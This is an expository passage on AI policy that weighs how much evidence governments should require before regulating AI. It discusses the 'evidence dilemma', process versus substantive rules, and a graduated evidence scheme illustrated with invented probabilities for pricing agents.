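People who work on AI policy disagree about how much evidence governments should require before they regulate. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, describe an "evidence dilemma" in which AI systems improve quickly but evidence about their risks arrives slowly. Governments that act too early may get stuck with ineffective rules, and those that wait may expose people to serious harm. A United Nations scientific panel warned in July 2026 that it may be too late to act by the time the evidence is clear, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026).

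Critics of early regulation worry more about bad rules. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell quote several of them in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025). Martin Casado, a technology investor, argues that governments should depart from existing rules only once they understand the marginal risk, meaning the risk AI adds to that of existing computer systems. The computer scientist Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors want a high standard of evidence for "highly committal" policies. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that estimates of the probability of disaster from a very advanced AI are not meaningful, because there are no past cases to check them against.

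That last objection would also apply to a calculated threshold if the harm had no precedent. The objection is weaker for prices, because researchers have measured the effects of earlier pricing software and can run experiments with new agents. Casado's question about marginal risk applies directly to prices, since human sellers collude too.

Casper and colleagues reply that if governments insist on strong evidence before acting, they may never get it. AI companies decide what to publish about their own systems, and they employ or fund many of the researchers who study those systems. Some harms are also hard to measure. Casper and colleagues compare calls for more evidence with those of tobacco and fossil fuel companies, which used scientific uncertainty to delay regulation. They also point out that the article by Bommasani and co-authors did not disclose the commercial ties of five of its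 17 authors.

The comparison with tobacco shows that companies can misuse calls for evidence, but it does not show that AI agents are harmful. In the food price debate, by contrast, Gilbert's 2010 evidence against index investment weakened once he added more years of data, so a government that had waited for those data would have avoided relying on a weak result.

Casper and colleagues distinguish two kinds of rules. Substantive rules limit what developers may do with their AI systems, for example by restricting the release of a certain type of model. Process rules govern how developers go about their work, for example by requiring them to register a system or report accidents. Casper and colleagues accept that limited scientific understanding can be a good reason to postpone substantive rules, but they argue that it is a reason to adopt process rules, because these produce the missing evidence.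 They list 15 possible measures, most of which require developers to document something. In their survey of seven jurisdictions in February 2025, only the EU required developers to monitor their systems after release and report on the effects.

The two sides disagree less than their language suggests. Bommasani and co-authors reserve their high standard for policies that commit a government heavily, and they also call for incident reporting and monitoring, though without giving regulators a particular role. Similarly, California's governor vetoed an AI safety bill in 2024, saying that rules had to rest on empirical evidence, but the state passed a transparency law the following year. Ziosi (2026) argues in *Trust but Verify* that California's implementation of this law will affect how other governments regulate AI. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026)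 also supports reporting by leading developers that would help researchers gather evidence.

The costs are still disputed. Casper and colleagues call the cost of unnecessary registration "practically negligible" compared with the risks. That is reasonable for a few large AI developers, most of which already keep such records, but less convincing for pricing agents, where a useful register might have to include thousands of shops. Most of Casper and colleagues' 15 measures concern the companies that develop AI models, but to study a class of agents, a regulator would also need records from the firms that use them.

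### A graduated scheme

An oversight body could combine these standards by requiring more proof for actions that are more costly or harder to undo. The probabilities in the table come from the invented example, so another class of agents would have different ones.

| Action | What the body would have to show |
|---|---|
| Require records | A credible way for the agents to cause harm, with a probability of about 4% |
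| Impose a temporary limit | A probability of about 25%, based on evidence from actual markets as well as experiments |
| Impose a permanent limit | A probability of about 63% if better data are coming soon |
| Make firms pay damages | That the agents more likely than not caused a particular harm of a stated size |

In this example, a permanent limit requires a higher probability than damages do, because an unnecessary ban destroys something useful, while damages mostly move money from firms to customers. People usually expect liability to need the strongest proof, and the argument for that is mainly about fairness. Firms should not have to pay for past conduct without good evidence that it did harm, especially if no rule forbade it at the time.

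Damages also require more than a probability, because a court has to establish that harm occurred, calculate each firm's share and identify who should receive the money. A regulator, however, can base a temporary limit on a forecast, as the US futures regulator could when it made its necessity finding.

Companies may object that reporting duties lead to tighter regulation, because a regulator that has the data will look for reasons to use them. Casper and colleagues respond that if governments decide to regulate because of the data, the cause will be the information, not the duty to report it. This answer is good if independent researchers can check the analysis, but weaker if the regulator withholds the data and publishes only the results that support a new rule.

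A low standard for investigations also means more false alarms. Suppose the body studies 100 classes of agents, 10 of which are harmful, with the same rates of detection and false alarm as before. It would flag about eight harmful classes and four or five harmless ones, so a flagged class would have a 64% chance of being harmful. If only two of the 100 were harmful, the chance would be just under 25%. The body might then need a second positive study to justify even a temporary limit.

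Limits can also stay in force for decades without good evidence that they work, as the US ban on onion futures has. A temporary limit should therefore expire on a fixed date unless the body shows that new evidence supports it. But firms that want the limit to end would then have a reason to withhold data that might justify keeping it. The EU's approach to missing evidence offers a partial solution. If firms fail to hand over the records they are required to keep, the body could presume that the limit is still needed until they do.

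The scheme could also leave serious harm without a remedy. Suppose agents cause 20 million households to overpay by $50 each, or $1 billion in total. No household would go to court over $50, and a court might reject a joint claim because the evidence gives only a 45% chance that the agents were responsible. The firms would then keep all the extra money. A lower standard for damages would help those customers, but it would also make innocent firms pay more often.

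It may be better to limit uncertain harm of this kind while it is happening, since a temporary limit requires less proof than an award of damages. But this works only if the body is willing to act. Asking for a report is easier than imposing a limit, and companies that profit from delay can always suggest another study. The body could guard against delay by announcing in advance what result would lead to a limit and when it will decide, even if the data are still incomplete.

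The order of the scheme should be flexible, because a reporting duty can cost more than a limit. A register of every shop that uses a pricing agent might cost $200 million a year, while a rule that agents may change prices only once a day might cost $20 million. If the two would prevent the same amount of harm, the body should require less evidence for the limit than for the register. It should therefore estimate the cost of each measure before deciding how much evidence to require.
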